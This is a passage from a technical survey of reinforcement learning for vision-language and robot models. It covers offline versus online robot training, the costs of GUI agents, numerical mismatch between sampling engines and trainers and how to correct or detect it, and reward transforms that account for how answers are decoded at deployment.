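The method depends on the quality of its teacher. If the teacher misreads the chart, the student learns the same error, and a developer training the strongest available model has no better model to use as the teacher. Yang and colleagues tested a related method, OPAD, which needs no separate teacher. It reinforces the model's own earlier visual attention in successful rollouts and discourages it in unsuccessful ones. OPAD averaged 46.1 on the 2B model and 57.3 on the 4B model, compared with 46.5 and 57.0 for GRPO. This result concerns attention, so it doesn't rule out self-distillation of tokens, but OPAD's target was no better informed than the student.

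### Robots that learn by acting

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are VLMs trained to output robot movements. Each movement changes what the robot's camera sees, so the software has to run the robot or a simulator to find out what happens next. This makes training cost more than it does for a task such as answering questions about a chart, where the image stays the same.

*OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares online and offline training on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The experiments use four of LIBERO's task groups, called suites.

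| | Online GRPO | OGPO, their offline method |
|---|---|---|
| Suites trained | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware | 8 A100 GPUs | 4 RTX 4090 GPUs |
| Time | about 175 hours | about 68 hours |
| GPU-hours | 1,400 | 272 |

If every suite took as long as the first, online training would need 5,600 GPU-hours for all four, about 21 times as many as OGPO, and on more expensive GPUs. That estimate is probably too high, because a developer doesn't necessarily have to repeat the run for each suite. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained one model with GRPO on 130 LIBERO tasks together and reached a success rate of 98.11%.

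The cost comparison also comes from the team that developed OGPO. It uses a GRPO run, whereas the online baseline in the team's accuracy results used PPO, so the figures don't show what a given success rate costs with each method. OGPO also learns from recorded attempts, including failures, and somebody has to collect those first.

### Why robot rollouts are slow

In a robot rollout, the model receives an image of the scene and outputs one or more movements. The simulator carries them out and returns a new image, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The model and simulator can't run at the same time within a rollout because each needs the other's output.

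Zang and colleagues reduce the waiting by splitting the simulated scenes into two groups, so that the simulator runs one group while the model chooses movements for the other. On ManiSkill, whose simulator runs on GPUs, this and a better division of the GPUs made training 1.61 to 1.88 times as fast as it was with rollout and training on separate GPUs.

Overlapping the model's calls with simulation helped much less on LIBERO, where the simulator ran on CPUs and was the main bottleneck. The model also chose about 15 movements at a time. If one call to the model took as long as one simulated movement, the model would account for only one-sixteenth of the rollout time, and overlapping the two could save at most 6%. Other improvements, including more efficient simulation, made the system 1.34 to 2.27 times as fast as the earlier SimpleVLA-RL on LIBERO and another benchmark. The 175-hour GRPO run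 already used the RLinf framework, so these savings can't simply be subtracted from its time.

The choice of online algorithm also matters more when rollouts take more time or compute. Zang and colleagues trained the same two models with PPO and GRPO on 25 ManiSkill tasks. On tasks like those in training, PPO reached 96.09% with one model and 97.66% with the other, compared with 84.38% and 94.14% for GRPO. They avoided most of the overhead of PPO's second network by adding a small output layer to the policy.

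### How much recovery offline data can teach

OGPO is meant to extract more from recordings than copying them would. It splits each recording where the gripper opens or closes, since these moments usually separate stages such as grasping and placing an object. Every stage of a successful recording counts as completed. For failed recordings, a VLM classifies each stage as completed or not, based on its first, middle and last frames.

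These labels become rewards for progress, and a value function learns to predict future reward from each image. An action's advantage $A_t$ is how much better things went than the value function predicted. OGPO then copies each recorded action with a weight of

$$\omega_t = \min\big(e^{A_t/\beta},\,20\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 1 gives an action a weight of 2.7, and an advantage of −1 gives it 0.37. The weight never becomes negative, so OGPO only copies bad actions less, whereas GRPO pushes the policy away from them. A separate fine-tuning term keeps the policy close to successful demonstrations.

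The table compares success rates on LIBERO. OGPO and PPO started from the same model, which had learned from only a few demonstrations.

| Training | Four-suite average | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on all demonstrations | 96.85% | 92.4% |
| OGPO | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Online PPO | 98.0% | 94.0% |

On LIBERO, OGPO came within a point of online training, but fine-tuning on all the demonstrations came almost as close, so the benchmark may now be too easy to separate the methods. On the 50 tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, OGPO averaged 81.0% and PPO 85.8%. Most of the gap came from the hardest group of tasks, where OGPO scored 73.6% and PPO 92.0%. OGPO was slightly ahead on the second-hardest group.

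Gao and colleagues also disturbed the robot during LIBERO tasks, which directly tests whether offline training can teach recovery. When they reversed the gripper command for 20 steps, making the robot drop or fail to grasp an object, the fully fine-tuned model succeeded 76.8% of the time and OGPO 87.7%. When they added random noise to the movements, the fine-tuned model succeeded 86.6% of the time and OGPO 96.2%. But when they changed the camera angle, OGPO succeeded 61.5% of the time, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 62.8%.

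Offline training can therefore teach a robot to recover in some cases if the recordings contain useful partial successes and failures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help with states far outside those recordings. They didn't include an online-trained model in the disturbance tests, so it isn't clear how much of the possible improvement OGPO achieved.

### Agents that operate a screen

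An agent that clicks and types has a similar problem. InternVL3.5 learned to use graphical interfaces from fixed supervised data. Its largest model scored 92.9% on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen, but it completed only 18.0% of tasks on WindowsAgentArena and 11.7% on WebArena-Lite-v2, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

Accuracy on single screenshots is a poor guide to performance on a whole task because mistakes add up over many steps. An agent that clicked correctly 92.9% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would complete 48% of ten-step tasks and 11% of 30-step tasks. This calculation doesn't explain the scores by itself, since real agents can sometimes undo mistakes and also fail because they plan badly.

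Training such an agent online would take far more computation than training a model to read charts. Qwen2.5-VL represents a 1,920×1,080 screenshot with 2,691 visual tokens. A 50-step rollout with a new screenshot at each step therefore contains about 135,000 visual tokens, and eight rollouts contain over a million. Eight answers about one chart can share a single pass over the image, but the agent's rollouts diverge after the first action, so they can share only the pass over the first screenshot.

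The applications also need time to respond. At two seconds per action, a 50-step rollout includes 100 seconds of waiting. A developer can run many rollouts at once to keep the GPUs busy, but each needs its own copy of the applications. It makes sense to get as much as possible from recorded sessions first, then use online training for tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds but often fails to recover from its own mistakes.

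## Keeping the sampling engine and the trainer in agreement

Online training assumes that each rollout comes from the policy the trainer is updating. But in most systems the sampler (often vLLM or SGLang) and the trainer (often FSDP or Megatron) are separate programs that can compute different probabilities for the same token. Almost all measurements of this training-inference mismatch come from text-only models, but the language model inside a VLM does the same arithmetic.

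### Why the same weights give different probabilities

GPUs round numbers throughout a calculation, so the result depends on the order of the steps. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Real errors are much smaller because GPU routines usually keep running totals in a more precise format, but the routines still round the values each layer passes to the next.

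The sampler and trainer add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the low-level routines for operations such as attention. The sampler's kernels produce one token at a time, while the trainer's process a whole answer at once. Even a single kernel can give different results for the same input, because it may split a sum differently when the batch size changes.

Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few matter. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on an answer that Qwen3-8B wrote under greedy decoding. After "The problem states", the sampler chose "that", but the trainer would have chosen a colon and a line break, which it gave a probability of 56%.

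Some developers accept a wider gap in return for speed. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *QaRL* that rollout takes roughly 70% of RL training time. Quantizing the sampler (storing its weights in eight or four bits instead of 16) makes rollout faster but moves the sampler's probabilities further from the trainer's.

Besides rounding, sampling settings can make the sampler and trainer disagree. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* describes rollouts with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 95%, drops the rest, and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. If a sampler reports the probabilities from before the rescaling, each log-probability can be wrong by up to about 0.05. The sampler should also pass token IDs to the trainer instead of text, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence.

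### How the gap biases an update

Suppose the next token in the sales chart example can only be 2018 or 2019. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives 2019 a probability of 0.52. In the trainer, a small increase in the log-odds of 2019 raises its log-probability by half that amount and lowers the log-probability of 2018 by the same amount.

If both tokens have an advantage of 1, the reward favours neither. If tokens are drawn with the trainer's probabilities, the average push towards 2019 is 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.5 = 0. If they are drawn with the sampler's, it is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. Training makes 2019 more likely only because the sampler draws it more often. If both advantages were −1, training would make 2019 less likely for the same reason.

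Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this unwanted push the drift. It moves the trainer towards the sampler where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the drift, because advantages that average to zero across the group are still mostly positive after a correct reading of the chart and mostly negative after a misreading.

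### A steady error and a growing one

The sampling engine and the trainer produce numerically different results even when they hold identical weights. Asynchronous systems add a second difference, because their rollouts come from weights that are one or more updates old.

Li and colleagues separate the two by computing one extra probability. Let $\mu$ be the sampler's distribution, $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's current one, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ what the trainer computes when it loads the sampler's older weights. For a sampled token, leaving out the image and earlier text,

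$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag }\ell_t} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy }d_t}$$

For example, the sampler might give a token a probability of 0.300, while the trainer gives it 0.303 with the old weights and 0.360 with the new ones. The discrepancy between the sampler and the trainer is then ln(0.303/0.300) ≈ 0.010, and the lag caused by updating the weights is ln(0.360/0.303) ≈ 0.172.

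In tests on small text models, a sampler quantized to FP8, an eight-bit format, had a discrepancy of about 0.02 per token throughout training. A BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights had a discrepancy below 0.001, but its lag grew roughly 100-fold.

The lag grows because the trainer keeps moving, and a bad correction can make it move faster. If $\Delta_k$ is how far the weights have moved from the sampler's copy after $k$ steps, then

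$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + \eta\,(g_k + b_k)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ the gradient from on-policy data and $b_k$ the bias left after any correction. With outdated weights, $b_k$ grows with $\Delta_k$, and each update adds it to the next $\Delta$. Copying the weights to the sampler resets the distance to zero.

Li and colleagues tested this account by halving the learning rate. The distance then followed the same curve when they plotted it against the learning rate times the number of steps. A rule such as "at most four updates behind" is therefore safe only for a particular learning rate.

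### How small errors add up

Suppose the sampler's log-probability is 0.001 higher than the trainer's at every token. Over a 2,000-token answer, these differences add up to 2, so the sampler gives the whole answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability that the trainer does. If the differences had the same size but random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.045, a factor of 1.05.

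Differences between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities can't cancel completely on average, because their mean over the tokens the sampler draws is a KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that with BF16, the gap between the two probabilities of a whole answer widened as answers got longer.

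A large ratio for a whole answer isn't necessarily harmful. In the FP8 test, the difference in log-probability reached 8.9 on long answers, a ratio of more than 7,000. Once Li and colleagues corrected for the drift, the remaining bias was no larger than the normal noise in the gradient. The harm depends on whether the error varies with the gradient, which would systematically give some kinds of answer too much weight.

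### Correcting the gradient

Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the chart example, 2019 gets a weight of 0.50/0.52 and 2018 gets 0.50/0.48, which restores the average push to zero. But if the sampler gave a token 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.20, its weight is 20, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling limits the weight to a constant $C$, which Li and colleagues set to 2. With $A_t$ as the token's advantage, its contribution is

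$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)},\,C\right) A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

The limit reintroduces some drift for the tokens it affects. Each token's ratio also corrects only the choice of that token, not the probability of reaching that point in the answer. A ratio for the whole answer corrects both, but it varies so much between long answers that it slows training.

Score centering avoids ratios. It subtracts the average gradient direction that the sampler's probabilities would produce:

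$$A_t\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\right)$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. In the chart example it equals 0.02, the same as the unwanted push. Computing the sum requires the sampler's probabilities even for tokens it didn't sample, so Li and colleagues recorded the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens and estimated the rest. Recording them roughly doubled generation time.

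GRPO's clipping can also limit the policy lag, but only if the old policy in its ratio is the set of weights that generated the answer. In the PPO runs by Li and colleagues, the ratio instead compared the trainer's current weights with its weights at the start of each batch, so clipping couldn't control any lag from earlier batches.

When the lag is too large for a ratio to correct, the remaining option is to update the sampler. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread over the tokens:

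$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\rho_t^2]}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = e^{\ell_t}$$

The effective sample size equals 1 when every ratio is 1. If 99% of tokens have a ratio of 0.9 and 1% have 10.9, the average ratio is still 1, but the average squared ratio is 1.99, so the effective sample size is 0.50. Such a batch is only as informative as an equally weighted batch half its size. Li and colleagues recommend copying the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below 0.5.

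The proposed discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) centres the numerical discrepancy, clips the lag ratio against the sampler's weights, and resynchronizes when the effective sample size gets too low.

### Testing the corrections on a number puzzle

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a text-only puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training lasted 40 steps, and answers were limited to 377 tokens. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

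| Correction | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler | Quantized and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| DLC | not tested | 31.7 | 30.3 |

The model started at 8.2%, and on-policy training reached 46.5%. Score centering therefore recovered everything lost to quantization. With a stale sampler, score centering did much worse than the corrections that use a ratio, which supports treating quantization and staleness separately. The test set had only 64 problems, so the small difference between DLC and importance sampling with centering means little.

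The stale sampler was an extreme case because it kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. In a milder test on Qwen3-1.7B, the sampler was at most four updates behind. The uncorrected run still fell from 33.4% to zero, while truncated importance sampling reached 52.9% and DLC 55.9%, close to the on-policy result of 56.8%. Each result comes from a single run, and the harm also depends on the learning rate.

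When the sampling engine kept its initial weights throughout the run, importance sampling on Qwen3-1.7B ended at 0.5%. Its effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, when the trained model also began to diverge from on-policy training. DLC, which resynchronized once per run, averaged 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training. On Qwen3-8B, however, DLC reached 49.6% in its only run, slightly below the 51.0% for ordinary truncated importance sampling.

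DLC also took 113 seconds per step on the 1.7B model, versus 50 for on-policy training, although about 19 of those 113 seconds went to an unnecessary calculation in the software. Copying the weights after every step took only 1.2 seconds. A correction for lag is worth using only when asynchronous generation saves more time than the correction adds, for instance because a few answers are very long or a robot simulator is slow.

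### Using a more precise number format

Corrections leave the sampling engine and the trainer in disagreement. Qi and colleagues instead reduce the disagreement by replacing BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. BF16 uses eight bits for a number's scale and seven for its fraction, while FP16 uses five and ten. The extra fraction bits make FP16 more precise. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.00098, compared with about 1.0078 in BF16.

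FP16's finer spacing comes with a narrower range. It can't represent values above about 66,000, and very small gradients can round to zero. Training software avoids this rounding to zero by multiplying the loss by a large factor before backpropagation and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards.

In their main test, Qi and colleagues used 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter text model initially solved 20% to 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. They ran the test in two training frameworks, veRL and Oat.

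| Training | Highest training accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73% in veRL, 84% in Oat |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling, BF16 | 82% in veRL, 88% in Oat |
| GRPO with whole-answer ratios, BF16 | 95% |
| Policy gradient with importance sampling, FP16 | 99% |

The runs in the first two rows later collapsed. The run with the whole-answer correction stayed stable because the correction discarded answers with very large ratios, but it learned slowly. FP16 made training more stable across the algorithms tested, including on a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, and was as fast as BF16. Running only the sampler in 32-bit precision also stabilized training, but it made inference nearly three times slower.

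FP16 won't suit every system. Gu and colleagues report that gradients became invalid when they kept the trainer's main copy of the weights in FP16, even with automatic loss scaling. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may exceed the format's range. Changing the number format also doesn't fix outdated weights, so asynchronous systems still need to limit the lag.

### The deployment gap

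A corrected gradient improves the trainer's policy, but users receive answers from an inference engine. The best weights for one may not be the best for the other:

$$\arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] \;\neq\; \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_\theta}[r(y)]$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the sampler's distribution with the same weights. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap and argue that corrections can't close it. As evidence, they report that their best corrected BF16 run scored 95% on the training problems and 34% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while FP16 scored 99% and 39%. The corrected run also discarded answers and learned from noisier gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

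*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides more direct evidence. It checked whether training changed token probabilities in the intended direction during the first ten steps on a set of maths problems. With a standard sampler, 17.3% of the changes went the wrong way. None did with VeXact, a sampler built to match the trainer exactly.

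Matching the sampler to the trainer helps users only if the deployed model runs in the same software as the sampler. A developer who trains with a BF16 sampler and then deploys a four-bit version introduces a new mismatch that won't appear in the training logs. Qi and colleagues found little difference when they ran one existing model in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit precision, so changing the format isn't always harmful. But developers can only find out whether a particular change does harm by testing the final weights in the deployed software.

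Gu and colleagues make the trainer match a quantized sampler by running the trainer's forward pass in the same low-bit arithmetic, while computing gradients in higher precision. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts text model, the average maths score was 51.2, compared with 45.7 when only the sampler used low precision and 52.1 when both used BF16. Training was 1.3 times as fast as with BF16. If the developer plans to deploy the low-bit model, this method also trains it with the arithmetic it will use in deployment.

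### What exact agreement reveals

VeXact is a sampling engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer. The kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in a fixed order whatever else is in the batch. The engine and the trainer therefore produce identical log-probabilities, so researchers can test whether numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run.

A mismatch between the sampling engine and the trainer can degrade training even without lag. In training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a run with the standard vLLM sampler began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run continued to improve, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. Both runs used up-to-date weights, so lag could not explain the difference.

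This qualifies the result on Countdown. Li and colleagues used an ordinary BF16 sampler for their on-policy runs and saw no collapse, but those runs lasted only 40 steps with short answers. The numerical discrepancy also stayed roughly constant in their runs. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse, with some tokens reaching a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. A constant discrepancy is probably more typical of a healthy run than of one about to collapse.

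The VeXact tests also show how a common training choice can hide the disagreement between the sampler and the trainer. GRPO software can take the old policy's probabilities from the sampler or have the trainer recompute them. If the trainer recomputes them, the ratio $\rho$ starts at exactly 1 and the disagreement does not appear in the log, even though the tokens still came from the sampler.

In a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B with recomputation, the estimated KL divergence stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40. The reward later dropped to nearly zero. Using the sampler's probabilities prevented that later drop, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93.

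The results for corrections are more favourable than Qi and colleagues suggest. Truncating the ratios of individual tokens and discarding answers whose total mismatch was too large produced almost the same reward curve as VeXact. However, finding the right limits required a comparison with VeXact, and discarding answers wastes the time spent generating them.

Gu and colleagues estimate that exact agreement also makes computation about twice as slow on average. For most developers, it is practical for a short comparison run when training fails. If exact agreement fixes the failure, the mismatch caused it. If not, the reward or the learning rate is a more likely cause.

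### Keeping the same experts

Mixture-of-experts models add a larger source of disagreement. In each layer, a router scores the groups of weights, called experts, that could process a token. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change which expert the router picks.

In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the trainer and sampler differed very little for a dense text model, but occasionally differed by a very large amount for a mixture-of-experts model. They compared the odds each program gave a token, meaning the token's probability divided by the combined probability of all other tokens. After RL, the ratio of the trainer's odds to the sampler's averaged 7.07, but the square of that ratio averaged 9.2 million. A few tokens can therefore dominate an importance-weighted update.

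Routing replay removes the disagreement about experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes recording which experts the sampler used for each token and making the trainer use the same ones. The weight of expert $i$ becomes

$$g_i = \frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the sampler used that expert and 0 otherwise, and $z_i$ is the trainer's own router score. Because the scores still come from the trainer, the router can continue to learn.

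*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that replay reduced the average log-probability gap from about 0.001 to 0.0001 in a model with more than a hundred billion parameters. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that replay made previously unstable learning rates usable. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows that replay is also practical for production training, combining it with FP8 in both the sampling engine and the trainer.

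A smaller gap doesn't always improve the outcome. *Relax* (2026) reports that replay cut the gap on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but rewards changed in the same way during training with and without it. Replay also doesn't remove ordinary rounding errors, so developers still need to monitor them.

Yu and colleagues propose a better limit for the importance ratios that remain. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are three times the sampler's. If the trainer's probability is 0.10, the importance ratio is 2.8, but if it is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.02. A fixed limit of 2 would cut the former and ignore the latter, even though the programs disagree equally in terms of odds. Their limit is

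$$\min\!\big(k_t,\;1+\lambda(1-p_t)\big)$$

where $k_t$ is the importance ratio, $p_t$ the trainer's probability and $\lambda$ a setting. It becomes stricter as the trainer's confidence increases. Among the corrections they tested, it gave the highest average score on five maths benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models.

### What images add

A text prompt is a list of whole numbers, so the sampling engine and the trainer can easily check that they received the same one. An image goes through several steps before the language model sees it, and each program may carry them out differently. Both must resize the image the same way, insert the same number of visual tokens at the same place, and give every token the same position.

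The model's input can change substantially if the sampler and trainer use different resizing limits. *High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a limit of 1,003,520 pixels, or 1,280 visual tokens, per image. That limit reduces a 1,920×1,080 screenshot from 2,691 tokens to about 1,222, if the software keeps the proportions and rounds down. If only the sampler applied the limit, the trainer would score the answer using a higher-resolution image than the one the model received when generating it.

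Such a large difference in token counts often causes an error message. Differences in pixel values, for instance from different interpolation methods or colour normalization in the two programs, can go unnoticed because they change the contents of the tokens but not their number.

Position errors can be equally hard to see. Qwen2.5-VL gives each visual token a row and a column instead of numbering all of them in sequence. An 896×896 image forms a 32×32 grid of tokens, so a question that follows the image starts 32 positions after the image begins. A trainer that numbered the 1,024 visual tokens one by one would place the question 1,024 positions after the image begins, which would change every attention calculation between the question and the image.

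The clearest evidence from a VLM comes from Anyscale's *Introducing Vision-Language Reinforcement Learning in SkyRL*, a blog post about the company's training software. In early versions, log-probabilities differed severely between the sampling engine and the trainer, and the developers attributed this to image processing and numerical precision. They then compared three ways of preparing the images while training on the Geometry3K dataset.

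Preparing inputs with the standard Hugging Face software or with reused parts of vLLM's input code led to growing differences between the sampling engine and the trainer, and to a collapse in reward. The problem was worse with a four-billion-parameter model than with a two-billion-parameter one. Training stayed stable when vLLM prepared each input once and both programs used the resulting tokens and image data.

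Anyscale published curves for this comparison but no figures for the size of the gap, and it has an interest in showing that its software works. Still, the result suggests that each image should be prepared once and the output shared between the sampling engine and the trainer, which takes little effort. The probabilities can still differ, because the vision encoder runs in both programs and can round differently in each.

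No controlled test like the one on Countdown appears to exist for VLMs, so it isn't known how much of a typical VLM's mismatch comes from image processing and how much from rounding. It also isn't known whether score centering works as well when the sampler and trainer use different versions of an image. A correction can reweight an answer, but it doesn't make those versions match.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) gives figures for a multimodal model, though it attributes the errors to hardware and numerical precision, which also affect text models. Collapse often began with one or a few tokens in an answer. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gave it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens, the average difference was around 0.001.

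Averaging the ratios over the whole answer can hide that token. If one token in 500 has a ratio of 0.01/0.4 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.993. This matters for GSPO, which uses that mean, and for anyone who logs only averages.

### Quantities to log

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* describes comparing the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities before every training launch. For a VLM, a useful test batch would include very large images, very narrow images, several images in one prompt and a video, because these are most likely to reveal differences in how the sampler and trainer resize inputs or assign positions.

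During training, the ZAYA1-8B team plots each token's probability in the sampler against its probability in the trainer. The points should lie close to the diagonal, and a widening spread is easier to notice than a small change in an average. In the team's experience, the first symptom of a mismatch is often slow learning or a plateau rather than a sudden collapse.

The table lists other useful measurements. The thresholds come from particular runs, mostly on text, so a developer should first record normal values for their own system.

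| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Visual-token counts, pixel values and positions in both programs | Any difference |
| Average and largest log-probability gap with identical weights | A rising average, or single tokens with a gap near 1 |
| Answers containing a token whose probability differs by more than 0.4 | A rising count, especially with rising entropy or gradient norm |
| Log-probability gap summed over an answer, grouped by length | Long answers drift much further than before |
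| Age of the sampler's weights and effective sample size of the lag ratio | An effective sample size below 0.5 |
| Share of tokens or answers that a correction truncates or discards | A steady increase |
| Accuracy of the current weights in the deployed software | Accuracy falls or stalls while training reward rises |

The effective sample size has to be calculated from the measured ratios. On Qwen3-1.7B, an estimate based on the average lag and a normal distribution predicted that the effective sample size would fall below one half at step 14. It fell below one half at step 11, because a few tokens had much larger ratios than predicted.

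Even these measurements can miss a failure when the sampler is outdated, because they use only answers from the old weights. When Li and colleagues ran DLC without resynchronization, two of three Qwen3-1.7B runs fell below their starting accuracy while the KL divergence on the sampler's text looked normal. The trainer had shifted towards tokens with a probability below 0.001 under the initial model, which the old sampler almost never drew. Generating and scoring a small set of answers from the newest weights every few steps would have exposed the problem.

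## Training for the way answers will be sampled

Even if the sampling engine and the trainer compute identical probabilities, the deployed system may use them differently. Standard RL maximises the expected reward of a single answer, sampled at the training temperature and length limit. A deployed system may lower the temperature, drop unlikely tokens, cut answers off earlier, or sample several answers and keep one. Because of this decoding mismatch, the best policy under the training procedure can be a poor choice for deployment.

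### Two policies

Suppose policy A always solves half the questions in a test set and never solves the rest, while policy B solves every question with probability 0.4. If the system samples one answer per question, A scores 50% and B 40%, so standard RL favours A. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For A, pass@8 is still 50%, because extra attempts never help. For B it is $1 - 0.6^8$, or 98%.

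Under other procedures, B's score also depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. The table covers two cases, assuming that each answer is a single token. In one, the wrong answers are spread over six values, each with a probability of 0.1. In the other, B's wrong answers are all the same value, which has a probability of 0.6. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. Majority voting returns the most common of several sampled answers.

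| Procedure | A | B, scattered mistakes | B, one common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, $T = 1$ | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| One answer, $T = 0.5$ | 50% | 73% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Majority vote of nine | 50% | 74% | 27% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 98% | 98% |

Best-of-8 would also reach 98% with B if the scorer always recognised a correct answer. If the scorer picked at random, B would fall back to 40%. B is therefore the better policy only for a system that can pick out the correct answer from B's varied samples.

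### Transforming the reward

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, treat a decoding procedure as a function $\mathcal{T}$ that turns the policy $\pi$ into the distribution of answers users receive. They measure success by the win rate $W_r^{\mathcal{T}}$, the probability that the trained model's answer earns a higher reward than the reference model's after both models have used the procedure. Their objective is

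$$\max_{\pi}\; W_r^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, which for a VLM would include the image. They prove that for any procedure there is a transformed reward $\mathcal{R}$ for which the usual KL-regularised problem has the same solution. If the procedure's output changes smoothly with the policy, the solution $\pi^*$ satisfies two equations:

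$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\mathcal{R}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{R}(x,y) = \left.\frac{\partial W_r^{\mathcal{T}}}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\right|_{\pi=\pi^*}$$

An answer's new reward is how much the final win rate would rise if the policy made that answer slightly more likely. The equations are circular because $\mathcal{R}$ and the best policy depend on each other. Solving them exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so the method approximates the solution in three steps.

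The first step, calibration, replaces the reward model's raw score with a rank. For each training prompt, the reference model generates 100 answers. A new answer's calibrated reward is the fraction of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting half. An answer with a raw score of 2.1 might outscore 90 of the 100 answers for one prompt but only 30 for another, so its calibrated reward would be 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the prompt.

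The next step transforms the calibrated reward $u$, which is an answer's rank among the policy's own answers, using a function $\Phi$ suited to the sampling procedure. Best-of-$N$ multiplies an answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With $N = 4$, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely and a median answer half as likely, so the policy's best answers matter most. For best-of-4, the team found that $\Phi(u) = e^{10u}$ works well. With this function, a rise in rank from 0.9 to 1 adds about 94 times as much reward as a rise from 0 to 0.5. PPO then trains the policy on the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

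The opposite case is an attacker who repeats a request until the model gives a harmful answer. The outcome then depends on the worst of $N$ answers, so the team uses $-e^{-10u}$, which penalises the lowest-ranked answers most heavily.

The tests used a PaLM-2 language model, and a larger PaLM-2 model decided which answers won. Its choices matched human preferences 76–78% of the time. Across a range of KL divergences, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best existing method's for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summaries of Reddit posts. The worst-of-4 win rate for harmless dialogue was up to 5% higher.

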